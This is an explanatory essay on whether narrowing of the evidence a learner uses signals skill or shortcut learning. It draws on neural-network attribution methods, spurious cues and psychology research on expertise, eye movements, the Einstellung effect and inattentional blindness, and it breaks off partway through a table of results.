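# Does narrowing evidence use during training signal genuine skill or shortcut adoption?

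## What does it mean for a learner to narrow its evidence?

A learner narrows its evidence when it bases its decisions on fewer parts of a problem as it learns. Psychologists study this in people who practise a skill. An experienced radiologist, for instance, may attend to less of a scan than a student does and still reach a better diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers see a similar change in neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current image and language systems. During training, a network's output often comes to depend on less of the input.

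When a person narrows the evidence they use, it usually looks like a mark of skill. Narrowing is harder to interpret in a network, because the evidence it still uses may coincide with the right answer only in the training examples. How concentrated the evidence is and whether it is the right evidence are separate quantities, and most of the confusion in this area comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of the other.

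### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons, each holding a number. To calculate a neuron's number, the computer multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. A common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, illustrate this with an imaginary network that sorts pictures of dogs, bears and humans. Its neuron for "two legs" has a large weight towards "human" and a tiny one towards "dog". They warn that real networks have no ready-made detectors for legs or hair. Real networks pick up patterns in the data, and people later recognise some of these as legs or hair.

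Training sets the weights. Researchers show the network examples that already carry the right answer as a label, and a loss function turns the mismatch between outputs and labels into one number, which is high when the network does badly. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves each weight a little way downhill:

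new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that the researcher usually picks in advance. Computing the slopes over the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so practitioners average them over a small random batch of examples, drawing a new batch for each step. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, treats this "minibatch" version as the standard one. An epoch is a run of steps that amounts to one pass through the training data. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, counts N single-example steps as an epoch when there are N examples. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. To follow a network through training, researchers typically save a copy after each epoch and compare the copies.

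In this procedure, the loss falls whenever outputs move closer to the labels. A learner can therefore reduce it using any property of the input that brings them closer, whether or not that property is the reason the answer is right.

### Core cues, spurious cues and shortcuts

A cue, which machine-learning papers usually call a feature, is any property of an input that a person or network could use to decide. For example, a network might be trained to say whether a photograph shows a cow, using photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. The animal's shape is a core cue because it is linked to the right answer wherever people will use the network. The grass is a spurious cue because it is linked to the right answer in the training data but not in later use. The grass is spurious because of the data, whichever network is trained on it, but it is a shortcut only for a network that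 comes to rely on it.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) contains the best-known pictures of this failure. A commercial image-labelling service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cattle on a pasture, but for a cow at the seaside its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". The paper tested this more systematically with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so each has a nearly constant background. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of animals in new images from those locations and 41% at nine locations absent from training.

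They then cropped every image to a box around the animal. Errors fell to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, so even with most of the background removed, the error rate at new places was still more than double. A fall in accuracy under new conditions shows that something the network used failed to carry over, but it does not identify the cue.

The present sense of "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped under one name failures that different fields had described separately, including dataset bias in machine learning and unintended cue learning in animal psychology. In its animal example, rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of maze walls were actually smelling the paint. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.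 To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network learned position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

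The same paper distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a network gets its training examples right but similar new examples wrong. Developers detect overfitting by holding back a random part of the data as a test set. A network that relies on a shortcut passes this test because the held-back images contain the same spurious cue. The shortcut shows up only in out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data where cues and answers are related differently than in training. An early warning would therefore be useful, since the ordinary test score can rise just as much for a network that has learned position as for one that has learned shape.

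*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, with a coefficient of one, as it was for the position of the stars and moons. Whether a cue is spurious depends on where people intend to use the learner. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had picked up hospital-specific marks on X-ray scans, such as a metal token, and combined them with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Those marks still predicted the label reasonably well at the original hospitals, but they were spurious for anyone who wanted to use the detector at a new hospital or wanted it to detect pneumonia itself.

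### Measuring which parts of an input count

An attribution is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to a network's output. The parts are usually pixels or words, so a researcher who wants a score for a cue such as "grass" has to add up the scores of all the pixels that show it.

The simplest method is gradient times input, which multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that value, with the weights held fixed. The multiplication can change which input looks most important. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy model of future capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes alone make the second investment look dominant, but if somebody puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050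 and 100.

A slope at a single point can also miss a cue that the network used. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline that represents the absence of evidence (such as a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0 in this example, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

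*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output score back to the input pixels. The method treats the output score as the total relevance and works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, down to the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common variant gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input when all the network's nonlinear functions are ReLUs, so for such networks agreement between the two methods is no evidence that either is right.

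*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks. The method uses the network's last convolutional layer rather than the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG networks of the time.

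Many text models, and nearly all current large language models, also contain attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input using explicit weights that add up to one. These weights are convenient because the model already computes them as shares. However, they measure how much of each part a layer takes in, not how much that part changed the answer, and Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found them only a noisy guide to importance. Researchers disagree about whether any of these measurements faithfully shows what a network used.

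The nearest human equivalent is gaze. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* reproduces several competing descriptions of how the eye moves. In the psychologist Keith Rayner's, the eye rests on one spot for roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is called a fixation, and then jumps to the next in a movement called a saccade. *A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking* describes a standard technique in which researchers mark areas of interest in the scene. They can then add up the fixation time in each area and divide it by the total to get that area's share of looking. This share is closer to an attention weight than to an attribution, because a person can stare at something and disregard it, or use something seen from the corner of the eye.

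### The effective number of cues

All these measurements reduce to the same form. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take the absolute size of each attribution aᵢ and divide by the total, so that each cue i has a share:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

They then compute the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one cue receives all the attribution and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n cues share it equally. Bhatt and colleagues call this entropy the complexity of an explanation and want it low because a human reader cannot take in a hundred reasons at once. Their preference is unrelated to whether the network's reasons are good.

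Raw entropy is hard to interpret because it isn't proportional to diversity. Jost's *Entropy and diversity*, a paper on counting species, compares a community of sixteen equally common species with one of eight. Their entropies are 4 and 3 (in base-two logarithms), although the first is intuitively twice as diverse. Taking the exponential fixes this. The effective number exp(H) equals n when n species, or n cues, have equal shares. When shares are unequal, it is the number of equal cues that would produce the same entropy.

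In this example, the cow photographs contain five cues, of which only the animal's outline is a core cue. One of three hypothetical networks spreads its attribution evenly across the cues, as a network early in training might. The other two have narrowed their attribution to fewer cues.

| Cue | Even spread | Narrowed to outline | Narrowed to grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the animal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
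| Grass | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Sky | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brightness of the image | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy H | 1.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Effective number of cues | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

For the even spread, H = ln 5 = 1.61 and exp(H) = 5. For the narrowed networks, the large share contributes −0.80 ln 0.80 = 0.18 and each small one −0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.15, so H = 0.18 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.78 and exp(H) is about 2.2. It is not closer to 1 because the four small shares, which total only a fifth of the weight, supply most of the entropy. The two narrowed networks have the same H and exp(H) because the formula sums over the shares without regard to which cue each belongs to, even though the network in the middle column would probably recognise a cow on a beach and the one on the right probably would not.

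Jost notes that splitting every species into two equal halves doubles the effective number. The same is true of cues, so a count over pixels and a count over objects are on different scales. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, describes a partial correction, which is to divide H by its maximum. Here that gives 0.78 / 1.61 = 0.48. Averaging shares across photographs can also mislead. If a network relies only on the outline in half the photographs and only on the grass in the other half, each photograph gives an effective number of 1, but the pooled shares give 2.

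The attribution method can change the effective number of cues even for a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the smaller input, so the effective number of cues is 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each, so the number is 2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

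Even a perfect measurement of concentration could not identify a shortcut by itself. The share that falls on the core cue would distinguish the two narrowed networks (0.80 against 0.05), but computing it requires knowing which cue is core. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that the best-performing remedies for shortcuts depend on this knowledge, in the form of human annotations that mark features as core or non-core. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) could follow the share of attribution on a spurious word through training because Dhayalkar had planted the word, giving about 80% of the training texts a marker that matched their label. In ordinary use, the worrying shortcut is the one nobody has thought to annotate. Concentration is attractive as a warning sign because it needs no annotations.

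Sound learning also narrows the evidence a learner uses, however. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a one-layer network with eight sets of attention weights learned a mathematical rule row by row. As the loss for one row dropped to zero, the entropy of two of the eight sets also dropped, and both settled on the pattern of the true rule. A test that flagged every fall in entropy would therefore have flagged this sound learning too.

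So concentration could warn of a shortcut only if the timing, speed or size of the fall in effective cues differed between runs that end on a shortcut and runs that end on a core cue. For example, a shortcut run might narrow within the first epoch while a sound one takes ten, or end at 1.5 effective cues while a sound one ends at 3. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, offers some support for tracking signals over the course of training instead of measuring them once. In a controlled shortcut experiment, summaries of how training signals had changed over time predicted later out-of-distribution failure much better than the signals' current values did. But any difference between shortcut and sound runs would also have to hold across tasks. A problem with one decisive core cue may well produce faster and deeper narrowing than a problem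 with six, even if neither involves a shortcut. The following sections examine whether a usable difference exists, beginning with people.

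## Do people use less information as they become expert?

Practice makes people faster and more accurate. Psychologists have mostly explained this by people performing each step of a task more efficiently, running the steps together more smoothly, or reorganising the task. In *The Role of Information Reduction in Skill Acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1996) proposed that practice also changes which information people process. According to their information-reduction hypothesis, people learn which information a task requires and then stop processing the rest.

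The hypothesis is that practised people process less information and that the information they drop is redundant. Laboratory experiments support both claims. Studies of working experts support the second claim much better than the first.

### The string-verification task

Haider and Frensch asked people to check strings such as M [4] R S T, where the digit gives the number of letters of the alphabet to skip. This string is correct because four letters (N, O, P and Q) lie between M and R, and S and T then follow in order. M [4] S T U would be wrong because five letters lie between M and S. The researchers placed every error in the opening letter-digit-letter triplet, so participants could have ignored all the letters after it, but the researchers did not tell them this.

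Response times can show whether people check the whole string or only the triplet. Checking every letter takes longer for a long string than for a short one, while checking only the triplet takes about the same time for both. Haider and Frensch compared response times across string lengths and concluded that participants gradually learned to limit themselves to the triplet, and that this ability depended little on the particular letters.

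Response times alone cannot establish whether people stop looking at the redundant letters or still look at them but stop checking them. Haider and Frensch (1999), in *Eye movement during skill acquisition*, therefore recorded where people looked. They concluded that people ignored the redundant letters at the level of perception, rather than reading and then disregarding them. In a companion experiment, they varied the triplet's position in the string. Its position did not affect how much people skipped, and keeping the position constant had only a slight effect, so participants had learned more than to look at one spot.

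Gaschler, Marewski and Frensch (2015), in *Once and for all*, followed the change trial by trial. They put the redundant letters first, as in C D E F G 4 L, where the triplet is G 4 L. A person reading from left to right would meet the useless letters before the useful ones. The experiment took about an hour and went as follows:

1. The researchers told students to check the whole string, since an error could occur anywhere, and to answer quickly while keeping mistakes below 10%. The examples and warm-up strings did contain errors outside the triplet.
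2. Over 426 practice trials in four blocks, students judged triplets with no letters, two letters or four letters in front. Half the strings were correct. The rest had their error inside the triplet.
3. Some strings appeared three times in each block and others once, and every block also brought in new ones.
4. In a fifth block, half of the incorrect strings with extra letters had their error among those letters, which until then had been safe to skip.

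The researchers excluded three of the 19 students for making too many mistakes. Among the other 16, response times fell during practice from more than four seconds to about two. In the first block, the students' first look at a string nearly always landed on the redundant letters. In later blocks, a large share of first looks went straight to the triplet, and students did not then look at the other letters before answering. Students sped up partly by skipping letters and partly by getting faster at the triplets themselves, especially the ones they saw often, probably because they remembered the answer instead of counting through the alphabet.

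In the fifth block, 11 of the 16 participants answered more than 90% of the strings with relocated errors wrongly, although the group's usual error rate was 7.6%. Gaschler and Frensch (2009), in *When vaccinating against information reduction works and when it does not work*, likewise found that people kept skipping in tasks where it caused many errors.

These errors make it harder to treat narrowing as a mark of skill. During practice an intact triplet always meant an intact string, so students who checked only the triplet answered faster and were still right. In the fifth block the same habit was a shortcut, because an intact triplet no longer guaranteed an intact string. An observer who studied the students' gaze at the end of the fourth block could not have told whether the habit would help or harm them, because that depended on strings the researchers had not yet shown.

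In *Information reduction during skill acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1999) concluded that information reduction is at least partly voluntary, because instructions changed how much people skipped. They told some participants to be as accurate as possible throughout, some to be as fast as possible, and others to switch from one aim to the other halfway.

### Many small gains or one decision?

Haider and Frensch first described the change as gradual, but they were less sure a year later. In *Learning-Mechanisms in Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1997), they examined six people individually, reanalysed their own earlier data, and found jumps in the learning curves. This matters for anyone who hopes to learn something from how narrowing unfolds, since gradual and sudden changes would need to be monitored differently.

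The case for gradual change comes from Lee and Anderson (2001), in *Does learning a complex task have to be complex?*, who studied people learning an air-traffic-control task. By Gaschler and colleagues' account, they traced much of the improvement to people spending less time looking at irrelevant parts of the screen, and described the decline with a power function:

T = A + B / Nᶜ

Here T is the looking time on a trial, N is the number of trials so far, A is the level at which looking time finally settles, B is how far above A it starts, and c sets the speed of learning. The curve falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. For example, with A = 0, B = 400 milliseconds and c = 0.5, looking time is 400 milliseconds on the first trial, 200 on the fourth, 100 on the sixteenth and 50 on the sixty-fourth. Anderson (2002) argues in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* that a hundred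 hours of learning consist of many brief learning events, each involving a small unit of knowledge, and the smooth curve fits this broader view. The opposing view is that learning depends on abrupt reorganisations, such as a switch of strategy or a moment of insight.

However, averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual, as Lee and Anderson themselves pointed out. Suppose four people each spend 400 milliseconds per trial on redundant letters and then stop for good, one at trial 50 and the others at trials 100, 200 and 400. Each person's time drops once, from 400 milliseconds to 0, but the group average falls from 400 to 300, 200, 100 and finally 0. Because the gaps between these drops get longer, the average resembles a power curve, even though no individual's times follow one.

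Gaschler and colleagues therefore fitted curves to each student separately. They compared the power function with a step function, in which looking time stays at one level until a certain trial and at a lower level from then on. Each function had three adjustable numbers, and the step function fit better for 11 of the 16 students. Its average error was 101.5 milliseconds, against about 107 for the power function, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Predicting data not used in the fitting is a better test. When the researchers fitted both curves to a student's looking times on one string and predicted the times on others, the average error was 108 milliseconds for the step function and 117 for the power function, a significant difference. The largest drops in looking time also often came late in practice, whereas a power function puts them at the start.

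There is stronger evidence that the change happened for all strings together. Looking time on the redundant letters fell at the same rate for frequent, infrequent and new strings, whereas people who learned to skip string by string should have begun with the strings they saw most often. The best-fitting moment of change came, on average, at trial 242 for frequent strings, 247 for infrequent ones and 263 for new ones, differences well within chance. Some people changed much earlier than others, but each person tended to change at about the same time for every string. Gaschler and colleagues infer that people first notice a regularity and then decide to exploit it. They do not extend this to every student, since some reduced their looking without any clear jump, and many kept glancing at the redundant letter next to the triplet.

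To rule out the possibility that students had only learned where on the screen to look, the researchers ran a second experiment in which copies of a single letter appeared at random positions. The 21 students had to report whether the number of copies was odd or even. For half the students, any display with more than four copies always had an even number, and for the other half always an odd one, so students who spotted this could answer those displays without counting. Four students never used the regularity, and three were using it by the end of the first block. The other 14 started later, and their time per letter fell by an average of 219 milliseconds from one block to the next when they did. When the researchers removed the regularity at the end, 12 of the 21 got at least 90% of the affected displays wrong. Nearly all the students could state the regularity afterwards, so they had known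 what they were relying on.

The parity task is closer than the string task to the way a network adopts a shortcut, because students judging parity replaced the core cue, the actual count, with a spurious one, the impression of a large group. Students checking strings only stopped using part of the evidence. In both tasks, the instructions ruled out the simplification, but people adopted it anyway once it worked.

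In Rehder and Hoffman's 2005 eye-tracking study, participants learned to sort figures into categories when, depending on the task, only some of the features mattered. Early in learning, they tended to look at all the features, even while their answers suggested that they were trying out rules based on just one. They confined their gaze to the relevant features only after their errors had largely or completely disappeared. People in that task therefore narrowed their gaze to save effort once they had a rule that worked, which was too late to give an early sign of which rule they would adopt.

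### Where experts look

An hour of checking strings is a poor model of expertise built over a career. In the meta-analysis *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) statistically pooled eye-tracking studies of people in sports, medicine, transport and other fields as they looked at pictures, films, diagrams and simulations. It covers 296 effect sizes from 819 experts, 187 intermediates and 893 novices. Pooling was necessary because the individual studies were small, averaging about 11 experts and 12 novices. The experts had about 11 years of experience and the novices about two.

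The researchers expressed each difference as a correlation, r, between −1 and 1, which is positive when experts scored higher than novices and negative when they scored lower. If the two groups are the same size, an r of 0.53 means that their averages differ by about 1.25 standard deviations, which is a large gap, and an r of −0.04 means that they differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

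| Experts compared with novices | r | Data sources | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations, whole display | −0.04 | 43 | 949 |
| Number of fixations, relevant areas | 0.53 | 8 | 185 |
| Number of fixations, redundant areas | −0.31 | 3 | 65 |
| Length of each fixation, whole display | −0.09 | 44 | 1,165 |
| Length of each fixation, relevant areas | 0.27 | 15 | 325 |
| Length of each fixation, redundant areas | −0.43 | 8 | 147 |
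| Time until first look at a relevant area | −0.31 | 7 | 125 |
| Distance between fixations | 0.30 | 8 | 196 |
| Response time | −0.38 | 37 | 1,050 |
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 46 | 1,175 |

Experts were faster and more accurate than novices, but they looked at nearly as many places. They fixated more often and for longer on the parts of the display that mattered for the task, and less often and more briefly on the redundant parts.

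The correlation of −0.31 between expertise and fixations on redundant areas is the most direct test of whether experts ignore what they do not need, but it comes from only three data sources with 65 people in total. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give it a 99% confidence interval of −0.35 to −0.27, which is far too narrow for so few people. One can reproduce their interval by dividing the spread between studies by the square root of the number of people, as if every participant were a separate study. The standard formula for a correlation gives an interval of roughly −0.6 to 0. The correlation for the length of looks at redundant areas (−0.43) is also negative and comes from eight sources, so the conclusion does not depend on the −0.31 figure.

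The near-zero result for total fixations is based on a lot of data, but it averages over considerable variation. Experts made fewer fixations than novices on still images (−0.22), slightly more on moving ones (0.05), and more in three-dimensional displays (0.27, from five sources). In studies that compared adjacent skill levels, experts made fewer fixations than intermediates (−0.25), and intermediates made fewer than novices (−0.23). If both differences held everywhere, the gap between experts and novices would be much larger than 0.04. But they come from small and partly different sets of studies, so the safest reading is that skill has no single effect on the number of fixations.

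None of these studies followed individuals as they became expert. Gegenfurtner and colleagues excluded training studies and compared existing groups, and they warn against reading the differences as effects of expertise. The groups may differ because people who quickly see what matters are more likely to stay in a profession. As with core cues, someone who already understood the task had to decide which areas of each display were relevant.

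### Seeing more with fewer looks

Two other theories explain experts' eye movements differently. Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory attributes expert speed to memory. Most people can keep only a few items in mind at once. According to the theory, experts develop retrieval structures, organised knowledge of their field that lets them quickly store new information in long-term memory and retrieve it when needed. If so, experts should take in each spot faster, and their fixations should be shorter everywhere. A meta-analysis by Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that experts' fixations were only slightly shorter (−0.09), and that experts looked longer than novices at relevant areas, which a general gain in speed would not predict. The meta-analysis gives this theory the weakest support of the three, at least as far as fixation length can test it.

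The holistic model, which Kundel and colleagues developed in radiology, is a more serious challenge to the idea that experts use less information. In this model, an expert first takes in the whole image, including regions away from the centre of gaze, and only then examines details. Skill widens the area from which a person can extract information at one glance. As the model predicts, the meta-analysis found that experts make longer jumps between fixations (0.30) and reach the relevant area sooner (−0.31). Gegenfurtner and colleagues also cite radiologists who detect cancer in a mammogram in a split second, and chess grandmasters who locate the pieces giving check without moving their eyes.

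If the holistic model is right, fixations are a poor measure of how much information a person uses. A radiologist who rules out most of a scan with peripheral vision and then fixates one suspicious patch will seem to have ignored the rest, although the whole scan went into the decision. The same few fixations can therefore be explained by experts taking in less information, as the information-reduction hypothesis holds, or by their taking in a wider area at once, as the holistic model holds. The string-verification experiments avoid this problem because they do not rely on gaze alone. Students who missed more than 90% of the relocated errors cannot have been reading those letters with peripheral vision well enough to use them. Tests that change the ignored part and check people's answers are much rarer in studies of working professionals.

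The balance between the theories seems to depend on the profession. *The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance* (Brams, Ziv and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 studies, 36 on sport, 19 on medicine and 18 on other fields. Most of the studies supported the information-reduction hypothesis, but in medicine the holistic model had stronger support. This difference fits the work, since much of the movement a footballer sees has no bearing on the next pass, whereas an abnormality may lie anywhere in a scan, and a radiologist who had learned to leave out whole regions would miss some. Brams and colleagues also warn that researchers in a field may mostly record the eye movements that matter to one theory, which would make that theory look better supported there. They conclude that no single theory covers every kind of expertise. The theories are also compatible, because an expert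 can take in the whole scene quickly and then look at a few chosen places.

### Amount, selection or both

As people gain skill, the most dependable change is in which information they use. The amount they use falls in some tasks, such as the string task, where the researchers included a part that nobody needed. In professional work, experts and novices look about the same amount overall, and wider vision may even let experts take in more.

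Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad (1987) reached a similar result without using gaze. They examined how strongly different pieces of financial information, or cues, influenced the judgements of professional auditors and accounting students. Both groups used about three cues, so by a simple count the professionals had not narrowed their evidence use. But one cue dominated the professionals' judgements, while the students weighted their cues more evenly.

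The effective number of cues would reflect this difference, but a simple count does not. For example, if a student weights three cues equally and a professional weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, both use three cues, but the effective number is 3 for the student and 1.9 for the professional. In this sense the professionals' evidence was more concentrated, although they discarded no more of it than the students did. Whether this concentration improves a judgement depends on whether the dominant cue deserves its weight, which experts can also misjudge.

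## When does an expert's narrowed attention become a liability?

An expert who concentrates on one cue or idea can miss something that matters more. Some of the clearest evidence comes from chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. On the standard scale, the average rated player has a rating of 1500 and the standard deviation is 200 points, so researchers can express the effect of a distraction as a loss of skill.

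### A good move that hides a better one

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar idea comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring out water using jugs of known sizes. One method solved all five opening puzzles and the next two, but those two also had a shorter solution, which more than 80% of people missed. On a later puzzle, only the shorter method worked, and 64% of these people failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the opening puzzles.

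Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two forced wins. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that players learn early, and the other was a less familiar three-move sequence. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched. Those who missed it then saw a second version, with one black bishop moved so that only the three-move win remained. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second version.

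| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 of 6 | – |
| International Masters | 5 | 3 of 6 | all |
| Masters | 4 | 2 of 11 | all |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0 of 11 | all |
| Class A | 2 | – | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | 1 | – | 1 of 8 |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0 of 8 |

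Every strong player who missed the shorter win found it once moving the bishop had ruled out the smothered mate, so they had not lacked the knowledge. This change was in effect an intervention test, and it showed that the familiar solution had been blocking the better one.

Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the distraction lowered performance by about three standard deviations of skill, since International Masters with the distraction did about as well as Class A players without it, and the next two pairs of groups also matched. The estimate is rough because Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, which sets no upper limit on the drop, and the other comparisons involve very few people. Other positions gave similar differences when the researchers simply asked for the best move. Players also underestimated the effect: twelve experts who had seen both solutions guessed that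 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but none did.

The effect weakened as skill rose, so it is not a drawback of becoming more expert. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found one after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who failed gave up after 8 or 9, so effort doesn't explain the difference. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that grandmasters know the less familiar pattern well enough for it to come to mind in those few seconds.

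In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded players' eye movements to find out what the others were doing in that time. They tested two new groups of Candidate Masters, one on each version of the position. Players in the first group found the smothered mate and then reported that they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed. None of them found the shorter win. In the second group, where no smothered mate was possible, players at first looked equally at the squares that mattered and at others. All of them found the solution, and they settled on the key squares shortly before announcing it. Both groups were therefore concentrating on particular squares towards the end, but only the second group was looking at the right ones.

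Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet explain this as a loop in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. Recognising a familiar pattern activates knowledge about how to deal with it, which directs attention towards features that fit. Those features make the first idea look better still, and the player gathers little evidence for any alternative. The influence continues even after the smothered mate is removed. Players who had first seen the version with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the second version, against 37 seconds for equally skilled players who had not seen the first.

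The bishop experiment is stronger evidence than the eye movements. A player still thinking about the smothered mate will naturally look at its squares, so the eye movements cannot show whether attention sustains the idea or only results from it.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, asked 17 experts and 17 unrated club players to choose White's best move in four positions. In each, a familiar checkmate seemed possible in one corner of the board but did not work. In the first position, the familiar-looking move was good, though not the best. Eight people in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that corner throughout. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked elsewhere.

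In the other three positions the familiar-looking move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the club players avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players who work out the consequences of a blunder see that it fails, but get no such signal from a move that is merely second best. That may well be right, but the comparison is between one position and three, and the one always came first, so practice or some other difference between the positions could have contributed.

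The same experiment shows that the share of time players spend looking at an area can reveal little about their skill. Averaged over the four positions, experts spent 62% of their looking time on the critical corner and club players spent 63%, yet the experts chose much better moves. The experts' visits to the corner were shorter and more frequent. Some who had found the best move were apparently working out how it would affect the pieces there, unlike the players who were stuck on that area.

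Radiologists have a related problem. After finding one abnormality in an image, they are less likely to notice others, which researchers call satisfaction of search. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the first finding may draw attention towards similar features, although the cause is still disputed.

### Gorillas in the lungs

A person absorbed in a task can also miss something unrelated in plain view, which is called inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small growths. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 29 by 50 millimetres, into five of the 239 slices in the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

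None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task saw the gorilla either, though people often cite the experts' result as a warning about expertise. Searching for nodules was enough to make nearly everyone miss it. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 samples with 1,153 people and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object. After weighting the samples, they estimated that experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28. The data therefore fit a modest advantage for experts, a modest disadvantage or no difference.

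The average hides large differences in both directions. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) added a case in which experts noticed less. They asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the sixth and last pair. For half the participants it was small and in an unimportant area near the edge, while for the rest it covered most of the print and looked like a patch of thickened ridges. The last two rows of the table give their results, and the other rows are selected from the samples that Ekelund and colleagues pooled.

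| Task | Unexpected object or event | Experts who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching lung scans | Picture of a gorilla | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Police vehicle stop | Pistol on the dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Judging whether road scenes are safe | Rubbish bin | 0 of 32 (0%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Watching simulated surgery | Head movements, leaking catheter (average) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
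| Nursing a simulated patient | Clinical signs needed for diagnosis | 10 of 21 (48%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla near the edge | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
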